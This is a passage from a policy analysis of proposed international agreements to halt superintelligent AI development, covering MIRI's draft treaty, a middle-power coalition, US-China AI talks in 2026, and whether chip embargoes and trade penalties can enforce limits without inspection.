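That margin would disappear if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, training a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 1/81 as many, and the same 16 chips could do it in about 18 days. The draft therefore also restricts research, which it describes as controversial and normally a bad idea. Better methods would also weaken a chip embargo, as substitution does, because the target would need fewer chips.

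MIRI's own explanation and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) set out the main rules by article:

| Articles | Rule |
|---|---|
| V–VII | Members gather their AI chips in monitored clusters, submit to checks on how they use them, and control the production and export of chips and chip-making equipment. |
| VIII–IX | Members ban research that leads towards ASI or would undermine verification. They forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist it anywhere. |
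| X | Members share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. A credible concern can lead to an inspection on a 24-hour timeline. |
| XI–XII | Members try to settle disputes. They can answer work on ASI with sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of hardware. |
| XIII–XIV | Members can revise the limits and amend the agreement. |
| XV | A member that withdraws spends 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and other assets that could produce ASI. |

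Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, MIRI expects an outsider's useful stock to shrink over time. Members would also ban imports of AI services from outsiders, which would protect their own companies from competitors that face no limits, much as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol protected makers of CFC substitutes. Members could later restrict raw materials, visas and wider trade. Countries that join would get access to the members' computing clusters, and poorer ones would receive technical help.

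The penalties in Article XII apply to both members and non-members, so a country that leaves can still be penalized if it starts work on ASI. The NPT is much more lenient, since a member can leave on three months' notice without having to dismantle anything first.

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body could change the limits immediately if delay were dangerous, and the change would last for 30 days unless the Council objected. Scher and colleagues also want each superpower to be able to check compliance independently, so that neither has to trust an inspector it did not choose. But a two-member council has no majority when one member accuses the other, a problem the 2025 truce also had.

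Several of the objections concern enforcement:

- **A sudden dash.** The chips would still exist, so a country could break the agreement and build ASI before anyone stopped it. Destroying the chips and their supply chain might turn this into a delay of a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep existing AI services available, and rely on strong verification and the will to act.
- **The cost of watching outsiders.** Monitoring is most expensive early on, when there are few members and many outsiders, so small countries have a reason to wait. MIRI's answer is that the large founding members would carry most of the cost at first.
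- **Government abuse.** Tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues reply that a company or government that controlled an obedient ASI would be far more dangerous.

*The Closing Window* (2026) considers whether leaders would carry out the harshest penalties. They might refuse to commit to military force, which would leave too little deterrence. It argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to act against others. This assumes they stay as worried as they were when they signed the agreement. American resolve to stop Pakistan's bomb, for example, gave way after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

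MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can treat a country that defies a ban. Both cases support the later steps in Article XII better than the economic ones, because North Korea built nuclear weapons under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world and Iran came close to having the material for several bombs.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Another design from that year starts with middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to ASI. They would adopt MIRI's verification system, or a similar one, and pressure everyone else to join. Their alternative is to side with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins.

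Members would ban exports of AI-related hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also list forbidden kinds of AI research, each with an agreed response. As an outsider's work became more dangerous, the members would together impose:

1. stricter export controls;
2. sanctions on particular targets;
3. broad trade embargoes;
4. full economic isolation.

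In an extreme case, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Writing the responses down beforehand is meant to make them predictable, and acting together spreads any retaliation across the whole group. An agreed list would also make it harder for a nervous member to argue that a particular breach did not deserve a penalty, but someone would still have to establish what had happened inside a foreign laboratory.

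The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Rich countries would find the population requirement harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but have only about 9% of the population. The EU and India together would meet both requirements, though they would only narrowly meet the output requirement.

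The Montreal Protocol's threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals it regulated, so the treaty could not take effect without most of the market. A threshold based on output and population could be met without Taiwan or South Korea, which would leave the coalition with much less to withhold. The low threshold is partly deliberate, because it lets the group form before a superpower supports it. The proposal's designers expect each new member to make staying outside more costly, until one superpower joins to gain an advantage over the other.

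Critics of the design point out that the United States could put pressure on coalition members one at a time and make an early exit attractive, without having to confront the whole coalition. The designers accept that their first version does not deal with this. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but rely mainly on members' conviction that even a successful ASI would leave their countries under American control. A government that believed this would be hard to buy off.

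The earlier cases give the critics considerable support. South Korea and Taiwan, which supply most of the memory and chip fabrication, both gave up nuclear programmes under American pressure and still depend on American protection. Heavy penalties for leaving might keep them in an agreement, but would also give them a reason not to join. Japan and the Netherlands have more room to resist American pressure, though Dutch lithography machines contain American parts. Critics also argue that a superpower would accept enormous losses to reach ASI if it believed it was a few years away. This is partly why the design goes beyond trade penalties.

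### What Washington and Beijing had agreed

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the United States and China had one concrete understanding on AI until 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had also held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva that May, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

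Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September the two governments formally established it, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so its "SI Dialogue" covers AI in general, not only the ASI that MIRI wants to ban.

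EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments must report or what they should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

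On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

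The next day, Bessent said in an interview that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise is much narrower, since it would allow an autonomous drone to choose a target in a small clash.

The published terms attach no penalty to any of this. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained open after the summit. Washington was using its chip controls to keep a lead, which Bessent described as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington had not publicly offered to relax the controls in return for limits on Chinese AI, so China had no way to earn relief by showing restraint.

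## Whether economic cost can replace inspection in an AI agreement

Neither the United States nor China has attached a penalty to its promises on AI, but each can already hurt the other, the United States by cutting off chips and China by cutting off rare earths. The simplest enforceable agreement would use those threats. Each government would accept limits on its AI without admitting foreign inspectors, and would expect the other to cut off supplies if it broke those limits.

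### The case for relying on cost

Governments resist inspection because inspectors see more than they came to check. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected country. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives historical examples. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to gather information on civilian biotechnology companies, including trade secrets.

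AI makes this problem worse. The same data centre might both train a commercial model and process intelligence, and an army that relies on the centre's chips will not want a rival to know where they are. A government can also prove that it has a capability much more easily than it can prove that it has no secret team working on one. A government that relies on economic cost avoids these difficulties, because it can stop selling chips or magnets without entering anyone's laboratory or trusting anyone's word.

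Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that shared fear could provide much of the enforcement. People who want the United States to race for ASI assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and put survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a country about to lose the race would have reason to attack the leader's data centres. The leader might also lose control of its system. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

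Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table appears to swap these last two payoffs, but their definition requires this order.) If r is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r). Restraint is better whenever r is above one in nine, so even poor verification could be enough. They also write that fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

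They mean the cost of war, not of lost trade. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, which is a reason to doubt trade penalties too. Their conclusion also depends on a payoff of only 2 for a state that races alone. A government that expects to win and keep control might value that outcome at 12, and it would then do better by racing whatever its rival did. Bessent's description of an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is closer to that view.

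### Secret breaches

A cut-off deters a government only if the government expects someone to notice the breach. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide policing chips into three tasks: preventing misuse at monitored sites, keeping track of new chips, and finding chips at undeclared sites. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as the computing power needed for a breach falls. The table gives their descriptions of sites of different sizes. The last column shows how long each site, at the chip speed assumed earlier, would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

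| H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | under 8 months |

The largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where cooling towers would look out of place, and the smallest fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

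These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace all but around a million of the rest.

Higher training limits would be easier to enforce. Some proposals would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a run of that size would take 10,000 hidden chips more than six years.

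Supporters of economic enforcement can answer that a large enough loss makes up for a modest chance of detection, and that a secret programme needs people as well as chips. *The Closing Window* observes that few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. If no new chips escape tracking, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

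Tracking chips would reduce the problem considerably, but tracking is a form of verification. It would move some of the inspection from laboratories to factories and warehouses, where inspectors would learn less about a country's AI.

### A prize larger than the penalty

Suppose a government values a lead in ASI at 100 instead of the 10 used in the earlier examples. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain detection, permanent losses must exceed 11 a year to deter it. If the chance of detection and punishment is only 50%, they must exceed 22 a year. If detection is certain but the country can replace what it has lost within five years, annual losses must exceed 27 until then.

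If each unit is 1% of national output, the prize is worth a full year's output, and a permanent penalty would have to cost more than 11% of output every year. Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would shrink China's economy by 16.7% in the first year, which suggests that losses can be that large, but not that they would last. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, applies a condition set out by William Norris, a specialist in economic statecraft, that the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. It argues that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential.

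A rational government should also consider what a race might destroy. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include this risk in a simple model. They give the present balance of power a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If winning is worth W, the chance of catastrophe in a race is d, and the first country to defect wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability w, the agreement is stable when

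W × (1 − d) × w < 1

If W, the value of winning, is 1.5 and d is 10%, neither side gains by defecting unless its chance of winning is above 74%. If W is 2, that threshold falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, which could make defection more tempting than the model implies.

The model has no trade penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.1 that the defector pays whether or not it wins the race raises the limit in the first case from 74% to 81%. If a country that wins can ignore the penalty, the limit rises only to 76%.

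Gaining a lead quickly would make such an escape more likely. A permanent loss of 12 a year is worth 108, enough to outweigh a prize of 100. If the defector becomes powerful enough to end the sanctions after three years, the loss is worth only 29. Katzke and Futerman reply that a lead gained gradually gives rivals time to interfere. Aarne and Petrie judged in 2025 that if detection were almost immediate, a defector would need to gain a decisive advantage within perhaps hours, which did not seem plausible. In both replies, the victim needs early warning and protects itself by using force or restarting its own programme, while trade penalties contribute little.

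### Leverage that fades

A chip embargo becomes less effective as training methods improve, and they may improve much faster than the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year. If a model now takes 100,000 chips to train, 1,000 chips could do the same job in the same time after a little over four years at the slower rate, or after less than 14 months at the faster rate.

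Governments that expect an embargo may stockpile chips beforehand. An embargo imposed after a country has trained a dangerous model may also come too late, because a few chips may be enough to run the model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

Chip suppliers may lose their dominance as well. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing these estimates. A loss that starts at 12 a year is worth 43 today if it halves every five years and 63 if it halves every ten, compared with 108 if it is permanent.

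Governments could slow this decline. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. But tighter controls on equipment give China more reason to build its own, and advances in training methods are almost impossible to reverse. An agreement that relies on chip leverage at first would need other means of enforcement within a few years.

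### Checking without exposing secrets

Harack and colleagues hold that governments need both verification and enforcement. They think a few years of serious work could let one government check another's data centres without learning their secrets. The method would have four steps:

1. Hardware in the data centre produces a short code for each set of data. The code does not reveal the data, but anyone who later sees the data can confirm that it matches.
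2. The two governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.
3. The country under inspection sends its encrypted data there, and the codes prove that it has not substituted something else.
4. The other country's tests run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

Some AI chips already have features that could produce these codes. Engineers could also, perhaps after several months of focused work, put simpler devices in the network equipment. Nobody yet knows how hard or expensive it would be to install such a system widely, or whether it would withstand the best government hackers.

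Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that could begin immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. To check how a data centre uses its chips, inspectors could rerun a sample of its declared work and calculate whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model for users but could not efficiently train a large one with the other groups. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, but that greater physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

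Inspection today would therefore have to rely on the most intrusive methods, because those that best protect secrets are the least ready. The need for secrecy is a good reason to rely on economic cost in the near term, but it will become a weaker one if engineers get the less intrusive methods to work.

### The expectation that China will cheat

Dodge and Hochberg do not think any agreement would restrain China. They argue that American law would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so a slowdown that only the United States observed would help it catch up. Inspectors could not count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no visible physical change. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, cloud services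 and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

They have a strong case against rules on how people use AI. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Their case against limits on chips and large data centres is weaker, because these are physical objects that inspectors can count.

In Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example, Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, credibility failed because the other governments knew about the breaches but lacked the will to act. Harack and colleagues cite a more encouraging case from the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

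Leaks in the present controls are also an argument against unilateral denial. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought such chips through cloud services. If China evades controls that the United States runs alone, the United States has to detect violations even without a treaty. An agreement in which China also had something to lose might at least give it a reason to police its own companies.

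### Chips that carry their own checks

Aarne and Petrie propose a design that could combine verification with economic penalties. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside a casing that detects tampering. In one version, the processor would give other governments proof of what the chip has been doing, and they would retaliate "through other channels" if a country broke the rules or stopped providing proof. Those channels could include a trade cut-off. In another version, the chips would block forbidden training, and members could change the rules only if all or most of them signed the update.

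Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported how they were used, even though chips that block violations sound safer. A country that secretly learned to unlock its chips could build a lead while its rival's chips still blocked violations. If the chips only report, the rival can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a breach.

Chips could also require a regularly renewed electronic licence, which would make a cut-off take effect sooner. In the earlier comparison with rare earths, a chip embargo hurt China only from the third year, because its existing chips kept working. If those chips stopped working when their licences expired, and the ten years of losses began in the first year, the present value of the loss would rise from 19 to 23. For a government with a discount factor of 0.7, it would roughly double, from 4.4 to about 9.

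The difficulty is deciding who issues the licences. China would be very unlikely to install chips that the United States could switch off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, which would prevent a single state from switching off another's chips. But if China were one of those states, it could keep licensing its own chips after breaching the agreement. An agreement between the two powers would therefore still need another penalty, such as the loss of trade.

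Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Each side could build one of two processors that must agree before a chip will run, or build the casings for the other side's chips. Factories would need checks too. Thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, would give a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Older chips would lack these processors, so governments would still have to find and monitor them.

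### Why heavier penalties can keep countries out

If detection is uncertain, the obvious remedy is a heavier penalty. But a government that intends to comply must consider the chance that others will punish it by mistake. Suppose membership is worth 50 to a country, mostly through access to chips, and following the rules costs it 20. If it joins and cheats, it avoids that cost and gains another 30. Let F be the penalty, p the chance that a cheat suffers it, and q the chance that an honest member does. The three choices are worth

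joining and complying: 50 − 20 − qF

joining and cheating: 50 + 30 − pF

staying out: 0

The penalty has to be large enough to make complying better than cheating, but small enough to make it better than staying out.

| p | q | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest member accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 111 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 167 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 67 | 600 |

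No penalty works in the second row, because any penalty heavy enough to deter cheats also drives honest countries away. In the third row, better detection allows a much lighter penalty.

Mistaken accusations are quite likely in an AI agreement. A lost shipment of chips may look like a smuggled one, and Washington and Beijing have already accused each other of breaking promises that neither had defined clearly. Losing most trade would be an especially heavy penalty, so a cautious government would accept a joint threat to end it only if it had a good way to clear itself, such as inspection. A country that intends to comply may therefore want some inspection for its own protection, especially when the economic penalties are severe.

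The leading country also needs a reason to join. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning is worth 1.5 and the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race if no catastrophe occurs, it gains by joining only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. A trailing rival could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

### Which breaches others could see

Economic penalties suit some AI commitments much better than others. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on data centres with Harack and colleagues' judgements on chip sharing, computing rules and weapons.

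| Commitment | How visible a breach would be | What enforcement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying or withholding chips | Refused deliveries are obvious; smuggling and later misuse are not | Trade penalties, with chip tracking |
| Limits on large data centres | Satellites can find most sites above 10 MW, unless someone hides them | Trade penalties, with chip tracking to help find hidden sites |
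| Limits on training | Not reliably visible today; probably verifiable after about five years of serious effort | Inspection or monitored chips, backed by trade penalties |
| Limits on military use | Barely visible today, and only somewhat more so after five years | No adequate method yet |

A cap on the size of data centres would be the easiest of these limits to enforce through trade, because outsiders could see many breaches for themselves. But they could not tell from a site's size whether it was training a new model or serving customers. A government that wanted to avoid inspection might therefore have to accept a cap that covers both uses, at a considerable cost to its own AI companies.

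Governments sometimes accept promises they can't verify. Harack and colleagues note that great powers did so with biological weapons, partly because they doubted that a secret breach would seriously threaten them. The 2024 understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons may hold instead because, as China Focus points out, neither government would benefit if an AI system decided to launch one. The promise of human involvement in other military decisions is less secure, because an autonomous weapon could give its owner an advantage in battle by reacting faster than a person, and the other side might never learn whether a human had approved the attack.
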